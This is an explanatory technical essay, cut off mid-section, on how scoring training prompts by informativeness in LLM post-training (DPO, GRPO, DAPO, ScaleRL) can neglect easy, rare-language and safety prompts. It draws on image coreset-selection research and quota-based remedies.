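# Rare, easy and safety-critical prompts neglected when training prompts are chosen for their information value

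## How prompts are chosen for their training signal, and which ones score near zero

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. During post-training, developers give it prompts, such as the questions, instructions and requests users send, and adjust its weights to make better responses more likely. Each prompt takes time and computation, because the model has to generate responses and a person or program has to judge them. Many training methods therefore score a pool of available prompts by how much the model would probably learn from each one, then use the highest-scoring prompts first until the budget runs out. Easy everyday requests and safety prompts on which the model already appears to behave well score near the bottom, as do some prompts from languages and specialist fields that the pool barely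 covers.

Whether passing over these prompts does any harm depends on how a prompt changes a model's weights in the first place.

### From a prompt to a weight update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For a prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and training shifts those probabilities. In preference training the developer samples two responses to the same prompt, and a judge, human or machine, picks the better one. That judgement is a preference label. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way of learning from such labels. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons in which each response has a hidden quality r, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

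P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model is a second network that learns r from the labels. Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the labelled pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to increase reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is β times a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A kind of prompt can therefore be missing from the labels, so that the reward model has to extrapolate, from reinforcement learning, so that the policy gets no direct training on it, or from both.

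Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy under the KL penalty already encodes the reward it was optimal for, as r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels in any comparison. Putting r̂ into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO objective, an average E over labelled pairs:

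L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The gradient of the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, weighting each pair by σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the reward gap is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight is about 0.05 when the policy favours the preferred response by a gap of 3, and about 0.95 when it favours the rejected response by the same gap. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly therefore contribute less to training as the gap grows, though their weight never reaches zero.

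In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), they do reach zero. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and it uses groups of responses instead of pairs. For each prompt the policy samples G responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores each of them, and the algorithm compares every reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes response i more likely if its advantage, A_i, is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and seven of eight responses are correct, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +0.38, and the wrong one has an advantage of about −2.65.

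Now suppose all eight rewards equal the same number c. The mean is also c, so every numerator is c − c = 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so the formula as written gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the common practice of setting the advantage to zero in this case, while *BV-Blend* (2026) has a small constant δ in the denominator, which gives 0/(0 + δ) = 0. Either way, the reward produces no gradient. This is called a zero-variance prompt, whether the model got everything right or everything wrong.

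Zero-variance prompts are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.77% of 16,882 training steps had zero-variance groups in an ordinary GRPO run with eight responses per prompt on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

Such prompts still have some effect on training, because GRPO adds its KL penalty to the loss separately from the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 MATH problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, and found that the KL term dominated the update on them. This suggests that a solved prompt left in the batch still keeps the policy near its reference on that prompt, and that filtering the prompt out removes this constraint.

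### What labels and sampled responses cost

Human preference labels are expensive. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts a smaller contract with a labelling company at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. Larger efforts run into the millions. Labels also go out of date, because developers want them to concern responses from their current family of models, so they cannot stockpile them. Machine judges involve a trade-off between price and consistency. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, asked two OpenAI models to judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-3.5 agreed with itself only about 60% of the time and GPT-4 more than 90%, and they chose GPT-4 despite its higher price.

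Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, no one needs to label anything, and generating responses takes much of the training time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that it took at least half of GRPO training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share grows with response length. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model at a limit of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or above. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses for each of about 144,000 questions, or some 9.2 million responses in a single pass.

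How much compute a selection rule saves depends on when it acts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates filters that skip a prompt before the model answers it from those that discard responses after the model has generated them. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) add in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* that sampling surplus prompts and discarding the zero-variance ones often takes more compute than the training itself. This pushes developers to predict a prompt's score instead, for instance from its past results. However, a skipped prompt produces no new responses that could correct an outdated score.

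### The common informativeness scores

An informativeness score is a number that estimates how much the model would learn from a prompt. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the usual ingredient is the pass rate p, the share of sampled responses that a checker or judge accepts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the reward variance is

p(1 − p)

which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

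*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives this score a theoretical basis by presenting p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy that the penalty allows. The expression works as an approximation for large β, but it is not a true lower bound. At β = 0.1, it gives 12.5 for p = 0.5, while the paper's exact formula gives 4.3 and peaks near p = 0.1. Both expressions are zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so the error matters for choosing among hard prompts but hardly affects the claim that a solved prompt provides no training signal.

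The variance score also discounts easy prompts more than GRPO does. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the average size of an advantage in a large group is 2√(p(1 − p)). A prompt with p = 0.95 has 19% of the variance of a prompt with p = 0.5, but its advantages are 44% as large on average.

Response entropy needs no checker. It measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses, and Muldrew and colleagues estimate it from N samples:

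H(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(y_n|x)

A prompt has high entropy when the model's answers to it vary. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little consistent gain from an entropy-based rule over random choice. Its entropy estimate adds up log-probabilities over every token, so long answers score higher than short ones, other things being equal. A request that always draws the same brief reply, such as a stock refusal, scores very low.

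In preference training, other scores measure uncertainty about which of two responses a judge would prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this uncertainty is greatest when the two rewards are equal and the predicted preference is 50:50. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore sends near-ties for labelling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes another classic approach, which trains a committee of models and looks for examples on which they disagree.

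Muldrew and colleagues do the opposite, ranking prompts by entropy and then picking the pairs with the largest gap |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|. They reason that a confident prediction that turns out wrong yields a large DPO update. This disagreement shows how much "informative" depends on the learner. A near-tie gives a reward model new information, while a large gap is useful for DPO only when the judge contradicts the prediction.

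### Solved prompts, rare prompts and rare failures

Selection drops easy prompts because the model already solves them. When a competent model is asked for the capital of France or a polite reply to an invitation, nearly every sample passes, so p(1 − p) is close to zero. That score is accurate for the next update, but it doesn't predict how a thousand later updates on other prompts will affect the same ability.

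Rare prompts may get too little training even when prompts are drawn at random. If 3% of the pool is in a given language, that language gets about 3% of the training, which may not be enough to learn from. Scoring can make this worse. A reward model that has seen few labels in the language may give good and bad responses nearly the same reward, so the variance is low because the reward model is inaccurate. The score can also err in the other direction, since the model may produce scattered, high-entropy responses in an unfamiliar language, which ranks those prompts too high. A related problem is that scores based on uncertainty alone keep selecting near-duplicates. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by adding a term that rewards variety among the chosen prompts. That should help rare groups, provided the model's internal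 representation of text distinguishes them.

Safety failures can be too rare to appear in a small sample. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a certain kind of request 1% of the time. The chance that eight samples all look safe is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and the measured variance is then zero. Catching at least one failure with 95% probability would take 299 samples. Yet if users send a million such requests, the model produces about 10,000 harmful responses.

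The same failures are easier to see across a group of prompts than prompt by prompt. Eight samples for each of 200 such prompts make 1,600 responses, and if about 16 of them are harmful, the group's failure rate is 1%. Those 16 responses are scattered over roughly 15 prompts, so a rule that scores each prompt separately classes the other 185 as solved. The next time it samples, the failures fall on a different set of prompts.

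Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study this gap between testing and deployment. Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each query they define an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. One response to each of n queries then shows it at least once with probability

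1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

where each p now stands for a chance of failure. The probabilities differ widely between queries, and much of the risk often lies with the few highest. For that reason an average of 1% can describe two different models. One fails now and then on every request, and eight samples usually miss it. The other fails every time on one request in a hundred, and if the selector has never drawn that request, no amount of resampling the others will help. Even when it does draw the request, all eight responses are harmful, the rewards are equal, and GRPO has no gradient to offer.

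Jones and colleagues can forecast failures before any occur. They compute the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful output, which takes a single pass through the network, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimates came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. They used the probabilities to forecast deployment risk, not to select training prompts.

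### A pool of 10,000 prompts

A hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts shows how these effects combine. The training budget allows for 2,000 of them, and the selector uses exact scores. The score is p(1 − p), except for the rare-language group, where it is the variance of a reward model's scores on the same scale.

| Group | Prompts | Pass rate | Score | Places by top score | Places in a random draw (expected) |
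|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 7,000 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Hard problems | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Language the reward model reads badly | 300 | unknown | 0.02 | 0 | 60 |
| Safety prompts | 200 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0 | 40 |

Hard problems fill every place, with 500 left over. A somewhat larger budget changes little, because the first everyday request ranks 2,501st and the first safety prompt ranks 9,801st, after everything else in the pool. Judged by total score, the rule does well, with 500 for the chosen prompts against about 193 for a random draw.

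In practice, selectors have only estimates of the scores. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested how well repeated sampling reproduces a list of hard prompts, defined by a pass rate of 0.1 or less, for a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems. With 8 to 16 samples per prompt, the agreement between two such lists (the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either) was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 samples. A prompt can also score zero by chance. An earlier rule had set aside 218 prompts because they never earned a reward in training, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts.

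Noise of this sort would weaken the result in the invented pool slightly. If the selector estimated pass rates from eight samples, about 110 everyday requests would look hard enough by chance to be selected. The expected number of safety prompts selected would be about 0.1.

### Never learned, or learned and lost

A model that handles a neglected prompt badly may never have learned to handle it. In that case, every earlier version also does badly, and omitting the prompt from training left an existing weakness uncorrected. Alternatively, the model may have forgotten an ability or behaviour during later training. This can happen even when the training data contains no bad examples, because all prompts share one set of weights. An update that improves the answers to hard mathematics problems also unintentionally shifts the probabilities of responses to greetings, Swahili and requests for poison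 recipes.

Telling a gap from a loss requires testing the earlier version of the model on the same prompts, because either can produce a low final score. A gap requires new data that the pool or the reward model lacked, while for a loss the data already exist and the developer has to decide when to use them again.

Dropping safety prompts can lead to two kinds of error. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the developer's rules tell the model to refuse. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, as when someone asks how to kill a stuck computer process. A selector that drops refusals the model already gets right removes examples that guard against harmful compliance, and dropping easy harmless requests removes examples that guard against over-refusal. A model can lower its rate of one error by raising the other, so measuring only one gives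 little evidence of whether its safety training has survived.

### The case for selecting

There is a good argument for these rules, since a solved prompt may need no more training and its place can go to something the model cannot yet do. Bae and colleagues kept only prompts of intermediate difficulty and surpassed plain GRPO in fewer than half the updates, with average gains across five mathematics benchmarks of 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose which responses to send for annotation in preference training, and matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one sixth of the labels. They present this saving as most needed in low-resource and expert domains, where labels cost the most. With a good selector, a team that cannot afford to label everything could cover more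 rare prompts.

Skipping a group of prompts can even protect it. If a reward model scores responses in a language inaccurately, the differences between its rewards are mostly noise, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales that noise up to full-size advantages. Training on these prompts before the reward model improves could do more damage than skipping them.

None of this shows that prompts can be safely neglected. Bae and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, so their gains don't show how the method affects conversation, other languages or refusals. Skipping solved prompts is also safe only if the model can still solve them as it trains on other things. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reasoning problems that a model had at some point answered correctly in every sample. In 269 of 1,275 later reviews, or about 21%,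 the model gave a mix of correct and wrong answers. Nearly four in five reviews found no slippage, which supports skipping solved prompts, although these figures come from a run that kept bringing solved problems back for review.

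## Image classifiers trained only on hard examples, and the repair by quotas

The effect of removing easy examples from a training set is much simpler to test in image classification than in language-model training. Every image has a known label, the network starts untrained, and researchers can vary how much data they remove while keeping the rest of the training fixed. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examines why keeping the hardest examples works when a developer discards a little data but fails badly when they discard a lot. A coreset is a small subset that stands in for the full training data. The study involved no prompts or preference labels, so applying its lessons to prompt selection requires inference, although later work has tried parts of its approach on language models.

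### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes of equal size, such as cats, ships and trucks. Zheng and colleagues trained a network on all of them and gave each image a forgetting score, which counts how often the network misclassified the image after classifying it correctly earlier in training. They kept the images with the highest scores, which are the hardest, trained a new network on those alone and measured its accuracy on separate test images, averaging over five runs.

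| Share of images removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 94.33% | 93.40% | 90.94% | 87.98% | 79.04% |
| Highest forgetting scores | 95.36% | 95.29% | 90.56% | 62.74% | 34.03% |
| Quotas by difficulty, hardest images discarded | 95.40% | 95.04% | 92.97% | 90.93% | 85.70% |

A network trained on the full dataset reached 95.23% accuracy, so training on the hardest 70% of the images worked as well as training on all of them. Training on the hardest 10% gave accuracy 45 points lower than training on a random 10%. Choosing the hardest 10% by two other difficulty scores gave even lower accuracy, 28.06% and 22.33%, where random guessing would give 10%. Smaller subsets did not mean less training, because every run made 40,000 updates on batches of 256 images. With 5,000 images, the network saw each one about 2,000 times.

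On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, selecting images by forgetting score did not cause the same collapse. With 90% of the images removed, accuracy was 52.28%, almost the same as with random selection (52.34%), while selecting by another difficulty score reduced it to 9.93%. The scoring run made only 90 passes over the data, so an image could be forgotten at most 45 times, and many images had equal scores. Zheng and colleagues think the forgetting score performed like random selection because these ties were broken at random.

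### Distance from the nearest training example

They attribute the collapse to where easy images lie in the data. Easy images are typical of their class and resemble one another, so they form dense regions, while hard images are sparse. Removing a few easy images leaves plenty behind, but removing many can empty the dense regions, and most of the images the network is later given are then far from anything it trained on.

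Zheng and colleagues measure coverage as the expected distance from a new image x to the nearest image x′ in the kept set S:

coverage distance of S = E_x[ min over x′ in S of d(x, x′) ]

Here d is the straight-line distance between the two images' activations in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on all the data. The average runs over the test images, and a lower value means better coverage. With 30% of the images removed, the average distance was 0.492 for the hardest images and 0.496 for a random set. With 90% removed, it was 0.631 for the hardest images and 0.589 for a random set.

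The direction of the difference fits the explanation, but coverage distance can't fully account for the low accuracy. The hardest 20% of the images have a coverage distance of 0.580, slightly better than that of a random 10%, but training on them gave an accuracy of only 62.74%, against 79.04% for the random 10%. Hard images seem to be poor training material for other reasons too, perhaps because many are atypical of their class or mislabelled.

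The paper also includes a theorem, which assumes that a fraction p of the data is covered, meaning it lies within distance r of some kept example. It also assumes that the network has zero loss on the kept examples and that both the loss and the class probabilities change smoothly with distance. The loss on the covered data can then grow at most in proportion to r. The theorem applies the same limit to the average loss over the whole training set, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the set grows. This omits the uncovered data, which can add up to (1 − p)L to the average, where L is the largest possible loss. If a group makes up 3% of the data and the network fails on all of it, the average rises by no more than 0.03L, so the average is a poor way to detect that a small group is missing from the kept examples.

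### Quotas by difficulty band

The proposed remedy, coverage-centric coreset selection, still uses difficulty scores but reserves places for every level of difficulty that remains after an initial cut:

1. Discard a set share of the data from the hard end.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into bands of equal width. The experiments used 50.
3. Take the band with the fewest images, and divide the places still open by the number of bands still waiting. Draw that many images from the band at random, or take the whole band if it is smaller.
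4. Repeat with the next smallest band until none is left.

Suppose there are 100 places to fill from three bands, which hold 10, 60 and 500 images. An equal share would be 33 places each, but the smallest band has only 10 images, so all of them go in and the other two bands get 45 places each. The method starts with the smallest band so that any places it can't fill pass to the larger ones. A random draw would have taken about 2, 10 and 88 images, so the method roughly halves the number taken from the largest band but still includes many of its images.

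Using the forgetting score to measure difficulty, the method reached 85.70% accuracy with 90% of CIFAR-10 removed, 6.66 points higher than choosing examples at random. The 7.04-point margin in the abstract comes from a version that used a different difficulty score and reached 86.08%.

Using the bands without first removing the hardest images gave an accuracy of 59.35%, much better than 34.03% but still 20 points below random choice. Removing the hardest images without using bands gave 80.62%. With equal-width bands, a sparse band of extremely hard images gets as many places as a crowded band of ordinary ones, which takes up scarce places when there are only 5,000. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for discarding the hardest images: mislabelled images tend to have high difficulty scores, and a very small training set needs more of its examples from the dense regions. Discarding none of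 the hardest images worked best when 30% or 50% of the data was removed, but when 90% was removed, it was best to discard the hardest 30% of the dataset. They found these cut-offs by trial, in steps of ten percentage points. Since the scores also require a training run on the full dataset, a developer saves computation only by training further models on the selected set.

The selected set had a coverage distance of 0.592, slightly worse than the random set's 0.589. The quotas therefore brought coverage back to roughly the level of random choice. The extra accuracy must come from something else, probably the larger share of moderately hard images.

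### Small and difficult classes

A quota by difficulty protects easy examples as a whole but may do little for a small group among them. The invented pool of 10,000 prompts from the previous section has 7,000 everyday requests and 200 safety prompts. If the selector used exact scores and fifty bands, the safety prompts would have a band to themselves and all 200 would be selected. But when pass rates are estimated from eight samples, about 185 safety prompts and 4,600 everyday requests have a perfect pass rate and fall into the same bottom band. Roughly one in 26 prompts selected from that band would then be a safety prompt.

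CIFAR-10 can't show this problem because its classes are equally large. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used a version with unequal classes and a network pretrained on ImageNet. As the experiment removed more of the hardest images, the small classes lost a disproportionate share. Coverage-centric selection also starts by removing the hardest examples, in order to discard mislabelled ones. In a prompt pool, this step could also remove rare requests on which a model fails every time.

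Selection can also eliminate a class that was not small to begin with. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) examined a score based on how much the network's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, keeping the top 10% of images by this score removed some classes entirely, and the losses were mostly in classes that were difficult for the network. Selecting images by this score still gave arguably the best average accuracy of the methods compared.

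Their remedy sets a quota for each class from its error rate. If r_k is the accuracy on class k of a network trained on all the data, and d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, the share of class k to keep is

d_k = d(1 − r_k) / Z

where Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Take two equally large classes with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and a budget of half the data. The first class keeps 20% of its images and the second keeps 80%. When a class would need more images than it has, the unused places pass to the others. On CIFAR-100, with half the images removed, accuracy on the worst class rose to 45.4%, from 35.8% with the full dataset, at a cost of less than 6 points of average accuracy.

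Vysogorets and colleagues choose examples at random within each class, and they explain why with a model in which the two classes are overlapping bell curves. Removing the most typical examples barely moves the boundary between the classes, even if most of the removed examples come from the easier class. Removing examples at random, with the same number taken from each class as before, moves the boundary in favour of the harder class. A quota can therefore lose part of its effect if a score determines which examples fill it.

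Pruning does much less harm when it removes only a small share of the data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, removed 20% of ImageNet and found that accuracy on each class stayed close to its earlier level, with a very slight drop in the hardest classes. Because their pruning scores made class imbalance worse, they also kept at least half as many images in each class as an equal split would give it.

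All these quotas require the developer to know which group each example belongs to. Clusters can stand in for group labels, but *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) warns that clustering may split a large class and merge neighbouring small ones, and uses a small labelled sample to correct this. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) combines coverage with a small guaranteed quota for each class of object. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found a related side effect in text, where filters that remove harmful documents from pre-training data also reduce the presence of groups vulnerable to discrimination. Those filters score documents for harm rather than informativeness, but they also score each one without accounting for what the remaining collection lacks.

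### Tests on language models

An untrained classifier that never sees an ordinary picture of a cat has no other way to learn what cats look like. A language model entering post-training can usually answer easy prompts already, so dropping them risks making it lose that ability. Prompt selectors can also rescore the pool as the model changes, whereas Zheng and colleagues fixed their subset before training began.

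Prior training does not always prevent the collapse. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Speculative Coreset Selection for Task-Specific Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model for translation. When they raised the share of data removed from 20% to 90%, the overlap between its translations and the reference texts fell by 33.0% with one selection score that favours hard or influential examples and by 26.6% with another. At 90% removal, this overlap was 54.1 with coverage-centric selection, which uses equal-width bands, and 55.9 with a variant that adjusts each band's quota using a sample scored by the target model.

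Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five difficulty scores for choosing training examples, using two language models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random choice often did as well or better. They also grouped the training examples into clusters and measured how much each selected subset's distribution across the clusters differed from that of the full data. Accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They leave open whether poor coverage causes the low accuracy.

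They then built a selector that ignores difficulty. It groups the data into as many clusters as there are examples to select and draws one example from each. They compared it with random choice and four of the difficulty scores on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instruction data. With only 1% of the data, selection by two of the difficulty scores gave 7.5% and 11.5% on a set of reasoning tasks, against 47.4% for random choice and 48.6% for the cluster method. With 5% of the data, both recovered to 47% or more. Because the gap closed so quickly, it may reflect trouble with answer format more than lost reasoning ability. Across three benchmarks and five subset sizes, the cluster method beat random choice in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. Its results were more mixed on a programming test, where it beat random choice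 by 40.2% to 37.5% with a quarter of the data but lost by 31.8% to 36.5% with 5%. None of these tests measured refusals or rare languages.

Results from preference training directly support discarding the hardest examples. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked preference pairs by their DPO loss under models trained on other pairs. Training on the easier half of a widely used dataset improved win rates on a chat benchmark by 9–16% over ordinary DPO. Bad labels were probably not the main problem with the hard pairs, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in a second dataset didn't help. The best share of pairs to keep grew with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. However, the study selected pairs rather than prompts, and an average score on a chat benchmark gives little information about uncommon prompts.

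How much a model learns from an easy prompt also depends on the training method. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own responses, so the student can learn even when all its answers are correct. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared grade-school mathematics with very hard problems in this kind of training. Both produced large improvements, and the final average scores differed by less than two points.

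GRPO gives the opposite result. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, kept 10% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the same fraction that ruined the CIFAR-10 classifier. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training on the hardest problems raised accuracy on new problems by 39.4 points, compared with 34.9 for a random selection and 8.3 for the easiest. Easy problems soon became zero-variance prompts. In a 4-billion-parameter model, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest problems had a mix of right and wrong answers, against 34.1% on the hardest. For a model that began with lower accuracy, the hardest problems beat a random selection by only one point. The evidence that hard problems help beyond the training task is thin. It rests on a 15-question competition set, where the model trained on hard problems led the starting model by the equivalent of one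 question. Pikus and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks, so their results would not have shown a loss in conversation or safety behaviour.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of models to sort six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned instruction-following models on one level at a time and compared their accuracy on the other nine before and after. Training on hard questions often brought no gain on easy ones, and on a set of varied reasoning tasks it pushed accuracy on easy questions below the starting level. Training only on easy questions likewise failed to carry over to hard ones. On a set of school science questions, there was almost no change in either direction. Because Kordi and colleagues did not mix levels, their experiment doesn't show how many easy questions would have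 prevented the losses.

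## Reasoning training that drops solved problems, and problems lost again

Developers most often filter out solved prompts when they use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. A program can check each answer, which gives a pass rate for each set of responses. Under GRPO, a prompt that the model always solves adds nothing to the reward gradient. Several groups have reported higher accuracy, faster learning or more stable training with such filters. Others have tracked individual problems during training and found that the model later fails some that it had solved. All these studies used tasks with checkable answers, so applying their results to preference data is an extrapolation.

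### Filtering one batch at a time

DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a mild filter called dynamic sampling, which affects only the current batch. After the policy answers the prompts, the trainer discards those with zero variance and draws more until the batch is full. Discarded prompts stay in the pool and can return in a later pass through the training data. If 60% of prompts have zero variance, filling a batch of 512 takes about 1,280 prompts, but all 512 then contribute to the update, compared with about 205 without the filter.

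DAPO also changes how far a single update can shift the policy, how the loss averages over tokens and how the reward treats overlong answers, so its results don't isolate the filter's effect. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 61.8% on six mathematics benchmarks with DAPO and 60.3% with GRPO. Qin and colleagues, whose problems include images, measured 61.02% with DAPO and 60.25% with GRPO. Their GRPO baseline already had DAPO's looser limit on updates, so the filter probably accounts for a larger share of this smaller gain.

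This kind of filter may also keep a run from failing. In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 15,600 school mathematics problems with images and dropped the zero-variance prompts. Accuracy during training stayed fairly stable with the filter. Without it, accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply towards zero while the responses became much shorter. One possible reason is that an unfiltered batch contains fewer informative prompts as the model improves, which makes each update noisier. Meng and colleagues did not test this explanation and show only one such comparison.

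The filter was not enough for their larger model, with 32 billion parameters, which tended to collapse suddenly. They traced the collapses to excessively large policy updates. The first stage of training also reduced the model's score on a set of geometry problems from 74.0% to 56.7%, even though its overall performance improved. A second stage, with about 2,000 geometry problems and a KL penalty, raised the score to 70.2%. Because Meng and colleagues introduced the new data and the penalty together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

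### Removing prompts permanently

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, combine the best of many design choices in a training recipe called ScaleRL. One of its rules tracks each prompt's pass rate and removes the prompt from all later epochs once that rate reaches 0.9. Following earlier work, they reason that a prompt that has become too easy typically remains easy and only uses up compute. However, the rule also removes prompts the policy could still learn from. In their runs the policy gives 16 responses to each prompt, so at a pass rate of exactly 0.9 it gives at least one wrong answer 81% of the time.

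They judge each design choice by fitting a curve to the pass rate R on held-out problems as the training compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model, permanent removal gave a higher ceiling than drawing all prompts uniformly throughout training. Khatri and colleagues plot both curves but do not state the size of the gain in the text. Three runs of the full recipe suggested an error margin of 0.02 on A. The team later took one component at a time out of the finished recipe, but the runs they list include one for the zero-variance filter and none for permanent removal.

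The held-out set consists of 1,000 problems drawn at random from the same collection as the training data. It presumably includes problems much like those the rule removes, so widespread losses on them would have lowered the average. The comparisons of single design choices lasted only about two to five epochs, which limits how long any prompt was absent. But Khatri and colleagues also trained with the complete recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours, and accuracy closely followed the curve they had fitted to the first half of the run. This is good evidence that permanent removal doesn't ruin average performance on problems like those in the training pool, although an average can rise even while the model loses some of the problems it used to solve.

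Zhang and Stratos's method, ReNCE, trains on a prompt when at least one but no more than half of the responses are correct, and permanently removes it when more than 80% are. With the eight responses they sample, ReNCE trains on prompts with one to four correct answers, sets aside those with five or six for the moment, and removes those with seven or eight. A single lucky draw is enough to remove a prompt, and a model that solves a prompt 60% of the time gets seven or eight correct answers in about 11% of draws.

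The algorithm as printed would also remove prompts that the model cannot solve at all. It counts the responses that share the highest reward, so eight equally wrong answers would count as eight successes. Zhang and Stratos describe the rule as a filter for easy prompts, so their code may treat this case differently.

Training only on prompts with pass rates up to 0.5, instead of excluding just the zero-variance prompts, raised ReNCE's average from 58.9% to 63.0%. The same cap made little difference to DAPO, which scored 61.5% with it and 61.8% without. ReNCE learns by contrasting correct responses with wrong ones, and Zhang and Stratos suggest that prompts with few wrong responses give it a weak and possibly noisy contrast. The benefit of dropping easier prompts therefore depends partly on the training objective. Zhang and Stratos did not test permanent removal separately. They also report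 results from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best validation score in each run, which could hide losses later in training.

### How long solved prompts stay solved

Permanent removal makes sense only if solved prompts remain solved. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in tool calling, where a model must call the right external functions to carry out a request. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,300 single-turn tasks and a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,600 tasks from longer conversations. In both cases, only about 20% of the prompts gave the mixed rewards that GRPO can learn from.

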